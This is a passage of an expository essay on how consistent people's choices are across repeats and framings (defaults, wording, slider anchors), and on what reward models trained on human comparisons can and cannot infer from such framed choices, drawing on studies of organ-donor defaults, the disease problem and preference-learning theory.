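But a shopper with settled tastes might still walk away to save the effort of comparing. She may also reasonably conclude, after seeing 24 good jams, that she can buy one another day and loses little by waiting. The experiments are too short to show whether she comes back.

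The finding that people with clear preferences benefit more from a large range is closer to what the constructed-preference view predicts. People who already know what they want can look for it and ignore the rest, while others have to work out what they want as they compare options. But the experimenters mostly used unfamiliar products, so people may have hesitated because they didn't know the products rather than because they didn't know their own tastes. Someone may know exactly how sweet she likes her jam and still not know which jar to pick if she hasn't tasted them.

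## How much do people's choices and ratings vary when nothing about the question has changed?

People who face the same choice twice, days or weeks apart, usually give the same answer about 70% to 80% of the time. Claims about wording, anchors and defaults have to be judged against that baseline. Suppose 100 people answer the disease problem once in each wording and 40 of them switch. If 25 would have switched after reading the same wording twice, the change in wording explains only about 15 of the switches.

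Comparing groups avoids this mistake, since random switches tend to cancel out. In *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents*, respondents chose between two packages of care, or neither, and later faced one of the choices again. Only 57.9% picked the same option both times. If the two packages were about equally popular, random answers would have matched about 45% of the time. Yet no option's share changed by more than about four percentage points.

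People aren't fully consistent even when they choose with real money. In *A within-sample investigation of test–retest reliability in choice experiment surveys*, Mørkbak and Olsen had 25 people in Copenhagen make 12 choices, each among three bags of apples, one of which was always a standard cheap bag. One choice was drawn at random to count, and everyone went home with the apples they had picked in it. Two weeks later, the same people repeated the questionnaire and made the same choice 78.7% of the time, compared with the 45% expected by chance. Most could not say whether they had changed any answers. The few who thought they had changed some still repeated 83% of their choices.

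Gamper, Holzner and colleagues report a much larger test in *Test-Retest Reliability of Discrete Choice Experiment for Valuations of QLU-C10D Health States*. About 300 people in Germany and 300 in France answered 16 questions that asked them to choose between descriptions of health, then answered the same questions again four to six weeks later. The Germans gave the same answer 80.2% of the time and the French 70.6%.

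Longer gaps seem to bring more changes. Mørkbak and Olsen's review of earlier surveys, all from 2012 or before, gives the following rates.

| Time between surveys | Identical choices |
|---|---|
| Up to 4 months | 75% to 87% |
| 6 months | 64% |
| 11 months | about 60% |
| 12 months | just over 50% |

These surveys asked about different things, so time may not explain the whole decline. In the 12-month survey, nearly half the individual choices changed, but the average amounts people would pay did not change significantly. That looks more like inconsistency than a change in what people wanted.

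### Close calls

Mørkbak and Olsen found that people were more likely to repeat a choice when one bag of apples suited them much better than the others. In experiments on gambles, researchers have tested closer choices by adjusting one of the amounts until a person is almost indifferent, then repeating a choice near that point. People made the same choice again 70.8% of the time in *Experience and rationality under risk* and 76% of the time in *Ambiguity preferences for health*. In the health experiment, however, the amounts at which people became indifferent were nearly the same when measured again, with a correlation above 0.9. For example, someone who values a gamble at about $50 may accept $51 for it one day and refuse the same offer the next, but she will refuse $20 on both days.

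Exact amounts are harder to repeat than easy choices. In *Using willingness-to-pay to establish patient preferences for cancer testing in primary care*, 47 of 48 people gave the same answer twice when asked whether they would have a test, but only 14 of 42 named the same price both times. The first question was easy because nearly everyone wanted the tests.

Some of this inconsistency is deliberate. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked people to choose between lotteries and repeated some questions three times. When the repeats were far apart, 90% of people varied their answers. When the repeats came in a row, and people had been told they would, 71% still did. Nearly all the variation was on questions where neither lottery was clearly better. Of the people who varied their answers when the repeats came in a row, 79% said they had done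 so on purpose, often to hedge.

People asked the same question three times in a row may think the experimenter wants a different answer. But 29% of people also paid a small fee at least once to let a coin decide for them, which is hard to explain as carelessness or a wish to please the experimenter. In a follow-up, half of the people still varied their answers when the stakes were ten times as high. So a person who answers A twice and B once may be torn between them and have no single true answer.

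### Attitudes to risk

The largest collection of repeated measurements is about people's willingness to take risks. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined 358 measures from surveys that had followed 579,114 people over time. They estimated the reliability of each kind of measure, which is the share of the differences between people that is not random error.

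Reliability was 0.61 when people described their own willingness to take risks, 0.60 when they reported how often they did risky things, and 0.25 when they did behavioural tasks, such as choosing between lotteries. For reports of behaviour, reliability ranged from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical risks.

A reliability of 0.25 means that a few bets are a poor guide to which people are more cautious than others. It doesn't mean that people choose lotteries almost at random, because a score can also be unreliable when people differ little from one another, as with susceptibility to anchoring.

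The measures also correlated only weakly with each other, at 0.17 on average and about 0.1 or less between different kinds of measure. Random error alone can't explain correlations this low. If self-descriptions and lottery choices reflected the same trait, their reliabilities would allow a correlation of up to √(0.61 × 0.25) ≈ 0.39. Bagaïni and colleagues also found that reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed. Someone who drives fast and insures everything she owns isn't necessarily inconsistent.

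### Who should get the kidney?

People might make moral choices more consistently than choices about apples, since more is at stake. For *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, 52 people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions appeared twice in every session, mixed in with dozens of others and with the details in a different order.

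On three of the six questions, almost everyone favoured the same patient, and people gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. On the three controversial questions, they did so 86% to 88% of the time. Answers to one of these split 53% to 47%. The first patient would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependant, while the second would gain 20 years, had waited three and had no dependants. The patients also differed in weight and in how much they would be able to work.

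The share of answers that match a person's usual one is a more generous measure than the repeat rates above. If a person gives her usual answer with probability *p* each time, two of her answers match with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

With *p* = 0.8, that is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. The average and spread that Boerstler and colleagues report for the question just described imply that two answers from the same person would match about 80% of the time, much like the repeat rates for apples, while two answers from different people would match only about 50% of the time. About three fifths of the variation in answers to that question therefore came from disagreement between people, and the rest from people departing from their own usual answer.

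Misclicks did not cause the changes in people's answers. A window asked people to confirm each answer before it counted, and they went back less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over the answers that broke their usual pattern, an average of 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 seconds on the question about the 10 and 20 years. They changed their answers most when their other choices implied that the two patients had about equal claims.

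In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the exercise with 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. They did so more often when the patients differed in more ways that favored opposite choices.

Keswani and colleagues also looked for lasting change. They fitted a simple statistical model to each person's 60 answers in each session and compared the models' predictions. The predictions matched less the further apart two sessions were, though the relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.12). Some people came to rely on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered most to them or been tired of reading about eight features, and we can't tell which from their choices.

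In the interviews reported in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), four people changed their minds while explaining their reasoning about whether a feature should count at all. One of them came to treat the hours a patient could work as a sign of quality of life. These changes seem to come from thinking the question through, so an AI learning their preferences would discard the better considered answer if it treated the later one as an error.

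Keswani and colleagues trained a separate model for each person. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose repeated answers and session models were both unstable than for people who were stable in both. For the unstable group, errors also usually increased with the number of questions since training.

### People who judge AI answers

There is much less evidence on whether people repeat their judgements of AI answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions they had once asked, where one answer drew on stored facts about them. Ten of them came back three days later and repeated 75 comparisons. They favoured the same answer 68% of the time, which is what the formula gives for people who pick their usual answer 80% of the time. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had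 called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, that gap could be due to chance, but it fits the evidence on close calls.

The researchers then tested their reward model only on comparisons where people had seen a large difference. These made up 291 of the 673 comparisons in which people had preferred one answer. The model's accuracy of 72.8% therefore applies to the easier comparisons.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two AI models as judges and found that they changed about 14% of their verdicts when asked the same questions again. People were asked different questions, so this is only a rough sign that AI judges are more consistent than people. Consistency also doesn't show that a judge's verdicts are correct.

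Agreement between different people is better documented, but the figures depend heavily on the task. In a widely used set of comparisons released in 2022, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the hired raters 63% of the time. When Wu gave pairs from that set to 50 new raters, they matched the original labels 56% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement of close to 80% between people on a newer set of comparisons.

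Measured disagreement also depends on which answers people are allowed to give. When two people compared AI-generated research ideas in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), they gave the same verdict 44% of the time and picked opposite sides 10% of the time. In most of the remaining cases, one person saw a difference and the other called it a tie. If the form had not allowed ties, some of the people who called a tie would have picked a side more or less at random, and the data would have contained more contradictions.

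People can disagree with each other even when their individual judgements are stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI answers were. Agreement between raters, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.61 for the answers' form but only 0.33 for their meaning. Yet the same raters were highly consistent when they saw a pair again much later with the answers in reverse order. They apparently had different but fairly settled ideas of when two texts mean the same thing. People may be less consistent when judging which answer they like than when judging similarity.

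Wu's main experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. After the 50 raters had picked the better of two answers, the next page sometimes showed them the one they had rejected, described it as their choice and asked them to justify it. They did not object in 91% of 200 such trials. One rater had chosen an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the rater praised it as specific and accurate.

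This is weaker evidence against stable preferences than it looks. The page showed only one answer, so raters had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked. Some of their justifications fitted the answer they had originally chosen, and 40% of them showed some awareness of the swaps. A paid rater may also prefer to finish the task rather than dispute the answer shown. The experiment shows that the reasons raters give are a poor check on their choices, but it didn't test whether they would make the same choice again.

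### Changing the feedback form

A few experiments have changed the form. The closest to a test of defaults is *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), a preregistered study in which 410 people assigned themes such as vaccine hesitancy to quotations from community conversations. Some worked unaided. Others saw labels that an AI model had suggested, either as a line of text (with or without a note that they came from AI) or already highlighted on the form.

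People adopted many of the model's suggestions, and the mix of labels changed significantly. They felt more confident than the unaided group but worked no faster. When Schroeder and colleagues used the assisted labels as the correct answers for grading AI models, the models' scores rose significantly. A developer who graded models this way by accident would partly be measuring how persuasive the model's suggestions were.

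The suggestions came from capable models, so following them may have been sensible. People may also have kept the highlighted labels to save effort, as they do with other defaults. Suggesting some labels at random would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but none of the conditions included random suggestions.

The wording of a question also affects people's answers. An AI that learns people's preferences has to assume something about how they judge behaviour. They might go by the reward collected in the part they see, for example, or by how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible decisions. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that changing the question shifted people's preferences towards whichever assumption the researchers were aiming for.

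This differs from the framing effect in the disease problem because the questions may not mean the same thing. Someone who watches two delivery drivers can consistently hold that one earned more and the other made better decisions. When instructions are unclear, each rater has to choose which question to answer, and a learner can't observe that choice.

These two experiments cover suggested answers and wording. Neither showed raters an arbitrary number or varied how many AI answers they had to compare, so they provide little evidence about anchoring and none about choice overload. The evidence on those effects in earlier sections comes from shoppers and students and may not apply to people who rate text for a living.

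### What more answers can fix

Answers to the same question can vary because of random error, because people disagree, because they change their minds over time, or because the context pushes them in one direction. Collecting more answers helps only with random error.

Suppose people rate a cautious chatbot answer from 0 to 100 by moving a slider. Half of them like caution and would rate it 70 on average, and the other half would rate it 40, so the true average is 55. Random error gives each rating a standard deviation of 20. The slider starts at 80, which pulls every rating up by six points. With *n* raters, the average rating is then

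61, give or take 25/√*n*

where 25 is √(20² + 15²), the combined spread from random error and from disagreement. With 100 raters the margin is 2.5 points, and with 10,000 it is 0.25. But the average settles on 61 rather than 55. Neither figure describes anyone's opinion, since nobody's true rating is near the middle. If everyone's liking for caution falls by five points over the following year, the stored ratings will still average 61 when the truth is 50.

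A published reliability figure can hide all of this. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), people compared chatbot answers containing advertisements, some with the advertisement labelled and some without. The researchers repeatedly split the judgements into random halves and checked whether the halves gave the same results. Reliability was 0.975 with the label and 0.966 without it, so random error had largely averaged out. Both figures could be just as high even if the label had changed every judgement, because the change would have affected both halves equally.

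To separate the four sources, a researcher has to collect answers in different ways, not just collect more of them. Asking the same people again within days reveals random error, and asking them again after several months also reveals change over time. Recording who gave each answer reveals disagreement between people. To detect the effect of the slider's starting position, she has to randomize where it starts for each person.

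Repeating a question is especially useful for either-or choices, where random error doesn't fully average out. Suppose 90% of people prefer answer A, and everyone picks the answer they prefer 80% of the time. A's share settles at 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%, however many people take part. A would also get 74% in a second population where 74% of people prefer it and everyone always picks the answer they prefer. The two populations can't be distinguished if each person answers only once. If each person answers twice, the second population repeats every choice and the first repeats only 68% of them.

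## What can an AI infer from choices that depend on how the question was put?

Most reward models use the same formula to turn choices into scores. If two answers have scores r_A and r_B, the chance that a person picks A is

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Equal scores give A a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives it 73% and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The formula also works backwards. If a share p of people pick A, the gap between the scores is ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds.

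Economists call this formula the binary logit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that pooling many people's comparisons does not recover a neutral human preference, because the scores also depend on how the developer sampled and modelled the comparisons.

The formula has no place for the wording of the question or a pre-selected answer. The simplest way to include them is to add a context term, β:

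P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B + β)

β is positive when the context favours A and negative when it favours B.

### One frame is not enough

In the organ-donor replication by Chandrashekar and colleagues, 73.5% of people agreed to donate when the form had "Yes" pre-selected. The log-odds are ln(0.735/0.265) = 1.02, so the reward gap and β add up to 1.02. The gap could be 1.02 with no effect from the default, or it could be −1, meaning most people would rather not donate, with the default adding 2.02. More answers to the same form would not help separate the two.

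Randomly giving some people a different form partly helps. With "No" pre-selected, 62.5% agreed, a log-odds of 0.51. We know from this that β differs by 0.51 between the forms, but we don't know its value on either form. To find the reward gap, we have to assume that some frame is neutral.

| Assumption | Reward gap | Share who prefer donating |
|---|---|---|
| The form with "No" pre-selected is neutral | 0.51 | 62.5% |
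| The two defaults push equally hard in opposite directions | 0.77 | 68% |
| The blank form is neutral | 0.83 | 69.7% |
| The form with "Yes" pre-selected is neutral | 1.02 | 73.5% |

The data fit all four assumptions equally well. The wording on the blank form, "you need to select enrollment as an organ donor", could be read as a hint to enrol, even though that form seems the natural choice.

Some contexts have a natural neutral point. If raters favour whichever chatbot answer is on the left, swapping the answers gives B the advantage that A had, so averaging the log-odds of choosing A over B across the two orders gives the true gap between them. Averaging across "will be saved" and "will die" isn't guaranteed to work in the same way, because the two wordings need not shift choices by equal amounts in opposite directions.

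The developer also has to record which version each rater saw. Suppose the true gap between A and B is 1, and appearing on the left adds 1 to an option's score. Raters then choose A 88% of the time when it is on the left and 50% when it is on the right, or 69% overall. A reward model trained on the pooled choices would estimate the gap as 0.8.

Pooling can also change the ranking. *AllotNet* (2026) cites a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that when preferences depend on a context the model can't observe, the learned scores rank options by Borda count, meaning how often each beats the others on average. Suppose people rank three answers A, B, C in 60% of contexts and B, C, A in the rest. A beats B in most contexts, but B scores higher because it always beats C, while A beats C only 60% of the time. If the developer drops C from the data, A scores higher than B.

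*AllotNet* fits several sets of scores and weights them using observed features. That suits differences between cultures, where each set may describe what some group really wants. If the sets came from different frames, the developer would still have to decide which one to believe.

### How large is β?

The difference in β between two conditions is the logarithm of their odds ratio. The odds ratio between the two defaults was 5.93 in the original organ-donor experiment, so β differed by 1.78. In the replication, the odds ratio was 1.67, so β differed by 0.51.

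For the disease problem, Klein and colleagues report a chi-squared statistic of 516.4 from 6,271 people. If the two groups were equal in size and choices split evenly overall, about 64% of people took the gamble under one wording and 36% under the other, a gap of √(516.4/6,271), or 28.7 percentage points. The log-odds for these shares are 0.59 and −0.59, so β differed by about 1.2 between the two wordings.

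The next table shows how much each of these would change the share of people who pick the favoured option.

| Share without the context effect | β = 0.51 (default, replication) | β = 1.2 (gain or loss wording) | β = 1.78 (default, original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 27% | 40% |
| 30% | 42% | 59% | 72% |
| 50% | 62% | 77% | 86% |
| 90% | 94% | 97% | 98% |

A context effect of 0.51 can reverse a majority only if at least 38% of people already prefer the option that the context favours. The threshold falls to 23% for an effect of 1.2 and 14% for 1.78. These effect sizes measure the difference between two opposing frames, so if the neutral point lies halfway between them, each frame shifts choices from neutral by only half that amount.

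A developer who relied on the original estimate of the default effect would overcorrect. Suppose she had only answers to the form with "Yes" pre-selected and wanted to predict answers to the form with "No" pre-selected. Subtracting the original effect, 1.78, from the log-odds of agreeing on the "Yes" form, 1.02, gives −0.76, which implies that 32% would agree to donate, whereas 62.5% did in the replication.

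### Moving everyone a little, or a few people completely

The formula with β assumes that the context affects everyone equally strongly. But the replicated shares would be the same if 89% of people ignored the default and 11% accepted whichever option was preselected on the form.

The gap between two conditions is the minimum share of people whose choice depends on the frame. In the replication of the default study, at least 11% would have answered differently on the other form. The true share is higher if some people go against the default. For example, if 20% follow it and 9% go against it, the gap is still 11 points, but 29% of answers depend on the form. At most, 37.5% could follow it and 26.5% go against it, for a total of 64%. For the disease problem, the minimum is about 29% in the replication and 50% in the original.

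Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how to learn what consistent choosers want, meaning people who would pick the same option under every frame being compared. Nobody has to answer twice. If a default only ever pulls people towards itself, anyone who goes against it must be a consistent chooser. With "No" pre-selected, 62.5% of people went against the form and agreed to donate. With "Yes" pre-selected, 26.5% went against it and refused. Because people got their form at random, the two groups should be alike, so 89% of people are consistent choosers. The share of them who prefer donating is

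0.625 / (0.625 + 0.265) ≈ 70%

The shares in the original experiment, 42% and 82%, give 0.42/(0.42 + 0.18), which is also 70%, although only 60% of people in that experiment were consistent. The default had a much stronger effect there, but the estimate is the same and matches the result from the replication's blank form. Some of this match is probably luck, because the original experiment was small and its odds ratios imply that about 77% agreed on its own blank form.

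### Where the method fails

The first of the four assumptions that Goldin and Reck's method needs is that the frame doesn't change what people want. In their example, someone who picks hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer is not being inconsistent, because the season affects which one she wants. A default that takes effort to change can still count as a frame, as long as the effort doesn't affect which outcome people would rather end up with. For organ donation, the assumption could fail if refusing feels more selfish in a state where everyone else is a donor, because people there would then face a different choice from people in other states.

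The second assumption is that the people who see each frame are alike. Experiments can meet this assumption by assigning people to frames at random, but it is doubtful when analysts compare New Jersey drivers with Pennsylvania drivers.

Third, the method assumes that consistent choosers pick what they prefer. If people make the same mistake under every frame, the method treats the mistake as a preference. For example, someone might take a smaller payment today over a larger one later, whichever is the default, even though they would be better off waiting. The formula doesn't correct for random errors either. If 90% of people prefer donating but such errors lower the recorded share to 74% on both forms, the formula gives 74%.

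The fourth assumption is that nobody defies the frame. People who distrust the state might reject whatever it has selected for them. The method would count half of them as consistent donors and half as consistent refusers, which would pull the estimate towards 50%. Without this assumption, we can say only that at least 70% of consistent choosers prefer donating.

The assumption that a change in presentation moves everyone the same way may hold better for defaults than for wording. In the replication, adding "Do NOT" to a request had opposite effects on two similar questions, so it probably didn't move everyone the same way on either question.

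Even when all four assumptions hold, the 70% applies only to consistent choosers. The share of the whole population who prefer donating could be anywhere from 62.5% to 73.5%, depending on what the other 11% want. If some people may defy the default, the range widens to between 36% and 100%. For the disease problem with an even split, the range is 0% to 100%.

To narrow the range, we need to know whether people who follow the frame want the same things as people who ignore it. They may not, because if changing a default takes effort, people with strong views are more likely to change it, and firm objectors will be over-represented among the consistent choosers. In data on a workplace pension, Goldin and Reck found that employees' sensitivity to the default was strongly related to their preference for enrolling.

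They suggest two ways to deal with this. One is to compare consistent and inconsistent choosers who are similar in other respects, such as age and pay. The other is to vary something that changes how easily people are swayed but not what they want, such as time pressure. For example, a developer could randomly give some raters longer to compare two chatbot answers. If the extra time leads some of them to stop picking the highlighted answer, their new choices show what that group prefers. The developer would need a further assumption to apply the result to raters who follow the highlighting however long they have.

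### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

Each of these methods relies on an assumption that can't be learned from the choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this is true in general. They model a person as a reward function (what she wants) and a planner (which turns what she wants into actions and contains all her biases), and the AI sees only the actions.

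Suppose a woman leaves "Yes" selected on the donor form. She may want to donate and be good at getting what she wants. She may not care either way and do whatever the form suggests. Or she may hate the idea and reliably choose what she likes least. All three explanations fit her behaviour, and watching her in more situations wouldn't tell us which is right, because we can extend each one to cover whatever she does. To prove this, we can define, for any reward function, a planner that ignores it and outputs what the person does.

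Scientists often pick the simplest of several theories that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Every explanation has to reproduce her behaviour, so a program that lists what she does and gives her no wants is about as short as possible. A realistic account of her wants and biases takes more code. Reversing both her wants and her planner adds hardly any code, so the explanation in which she hates donating is about as simple as the one in which she favours it. Part of this argument is only semi-formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language.

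They conclude that an AI needs normative assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and they compare this to Hume's point that we can't derive an "ought" from an "is". Asking people which frame they trust doesn't avoid the problem, because the AI has to interpret their answers too. A more flexible model doesn't avoid it either. *DeepHalo* (2026) lets the other options on a list affect a choice, which standard models rule out. Such a model may predict what people choose in each context without showing which context reveals what they want.

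The theorem shows that we need assumptions, but many of them are easy to accept. Hardly anyone believes that people reliably choose what they hate, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational. Cases like the donor form are difficult because several reasonable assumptions give different answers.

### When the assumed model is slightly wrong

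A developer who has to assume a value for β needs to know how badly a wrong value could distort the result. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies this problem for AI systems that watch people act. Its first theorem shows that a person can behave almost exactly as the AI's model predicts and still have a reward function very different from the one the AI infers. But the proof depends on an invented person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions in the data, which would be a strange coincidence in real life.

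Their second theorem covers people whose choices respond to rewards in a regular way (technically, the probabilities are strongly log-concave). For them,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of behaviour

where c is larger when small changes in reward have a clearer effect on behaviour. This constant can make a big difference. In a choice between two answers, mistaking a share of 50% for 51% changes the inferred gap by 0.04, while mistaking 98% for 99% changes it by 0.70. A small error about behaviour is therefore more serious when nearly everyone chooses the same answer.

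They also tested the idea on simulated players who were short-sighted or overestimated their control, and on ten real people playing a game in which they tried to land a spacecraft. The real players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed too early. As the AI's model of them became more realistic, its estimate of where they were trying to land improved.

These results are encouraging, but the theorem assumes that the data would identify the right reward if the model of behaviour were correct. In the donor example, a developer whose β is off by 0.3 gets a reward gap that is off by the same amount. That error is tolerable, but the theorem doesn't provide a way to find β.

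*Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations in which assuming the wrong kind of irrationality did far more damage than the irrationality itself. For example, a short-sighted person may head for a small reward nearby because she hasn't noticed a large one further away. An AI that assumes she is nearly rational will infer that the distant reward isn't much better. An AI that corrects for a bias people don't have risks the same kind of mistake.

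Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that human biases will affect raters' judgements and describes learning a model of those biases as an ambitious approach. Rohin Shah and others tried something similar in 2019 and, according to Hong and colleagues, concluded that it is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases.

### Changing the question or discounting the answer

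A developer can try to get people to answer the way a preference model assumes, instead of modelling how they actually answer. Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Participants learned the scoring rules of a delivery game, then compared pairs of routes. The researchers tried to get them to judge the routes either by the points collected or by the quality of the driver's decisions.

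Showing people the relevant number beside each route clearly moved their choices towards the intended rule. Training people to work out the number themselves also worked, though each group had only ten people. When the trainees played a different game, only the simpler rule, adding up points, still had a significant effect on their choices.

Rewording the question was the weakest method. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" had a small but significant effect, while asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game that involved chance, a question meant to encourage one rule significantly moved people towards another. These groups had nine or ten people each, so the results are uncertain, but they suggest that designers can't easily predict what a new wording will do.

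Training people to follow the rule the AI assumed didn't always help either. When people had learned to add up points, the AI inferred a worse reward function from their choices than from those of untrained people. The researchers attribute this to the rule itself, under which several reward functions can fit the same choices equally well.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, keep the question and give less weight to suspicious answers. They multiply the reward gap by a number, m:

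P(A over B) = σ(m × (r_A − r_B))

A language model estimates the probability that a bias influenced each answer, and m falls towards zero as that probability rises. (The paper calls this multiplier β, but it is not the context term used above.) In the main tests, three quarters of the training labels favoured the biased answer. Models trained with the adjustment were more likely to pick the unbiased answer than models trained without it, and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

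However, the researchers simulated the labels, and their questions had right answers, such as whether a woman is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. Logic can't determine whether someone wants to donate her organs, so for that question the language model would have to guess which answers were biased.

The multiplier also treats bias as random noise, even though a default pushes answers in one direction. Suppose every answer about organ donation came from the form with "Yes" pre-selected, and m was 0.5 for all of them. The reward gap that best fits the data would be 1.02/0.5 = 2.04, twice the gap without the correction. The method can help only if the developer also has less biased answers for the reward model to learn from.

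Response times could provide information that choices lack. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that an AI given only a few of a new person's choices can't always work out what that person wants, but adding response times removes this limitation. The proof uses a model in which evidence for one option builds up, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold. The larger the gap in reward between the options, the faster the evidence builds up and the sooner the person decides.

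In principle, response times could also reveal some context effects. If a default gives one option a head start, people who accept it should decide faster than people who reject it, whereas if people prefer that option without a head start, both groups should take equally long on average. But the model in the paper gives neither option a head start. A frame that changes how fast evidence builds would also be indistinguishable from a preference.

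### Is there always a preference to recover?

All of these methods assume that people want something definite and that the framing obscures it. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that on many questions people have no preference until someone asks. In the data they analysed, people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. For three pairs of requests that the researchers judged equivalent, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One person gave 100 to one request for help defeating a reactor's safety systems and 0 to another.

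This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases. Nobody in these data rated the same wording twice, so some of the large differences may be ordinary inconsistency rather than a response to the wording.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that raters who were more inconsistent gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Excluding highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. They conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards permissive judgements. But someone who rates every request 100 can't be inconsistent, so the limits of the scale may explain part of the pattern. Excluding inconsistent raters also has the same weakness as relying on consistent choosers, because those who remain may have different views from those removed.

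They consider the objection that a richer statistical model could account for all this. They reply that such a model would blur the difference between an answer that reveals nothing about a person's values and one that reveals something only while the framing stays fixed. The context term illustrates their point. If people have no opinion and follow the form, a developer can still fit a β and a reward gap to their answers, but the gap won't describe anything they want.

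Goldin and Reck's method can accommodate this view. If people who switch with the frame have no preference that counts, the analysis can stop at the finding that 70% of consistent choosers prefer donating, without guessing what the switchers want. But people who choose consistently across two frames may still switch under a third, so the number who count as having a settled preference may shrink as researchers test more frames.

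An AI can sometimes learn what most people prefer even when no frame is neutral. If a frame pushes everyone in the same direction and most people choose the same option under two opposing frames, most would also choose it at any neutral point between them. But Goldin and Reck show that if some people defy the frame, most people could prefer the option that loses under both. In the original disease problem, each programme won under one wording, so which one the students preferred overall depends entirely on which wording we treat as neutral, and there may be no fact that makes one choice of neutral wording correct.
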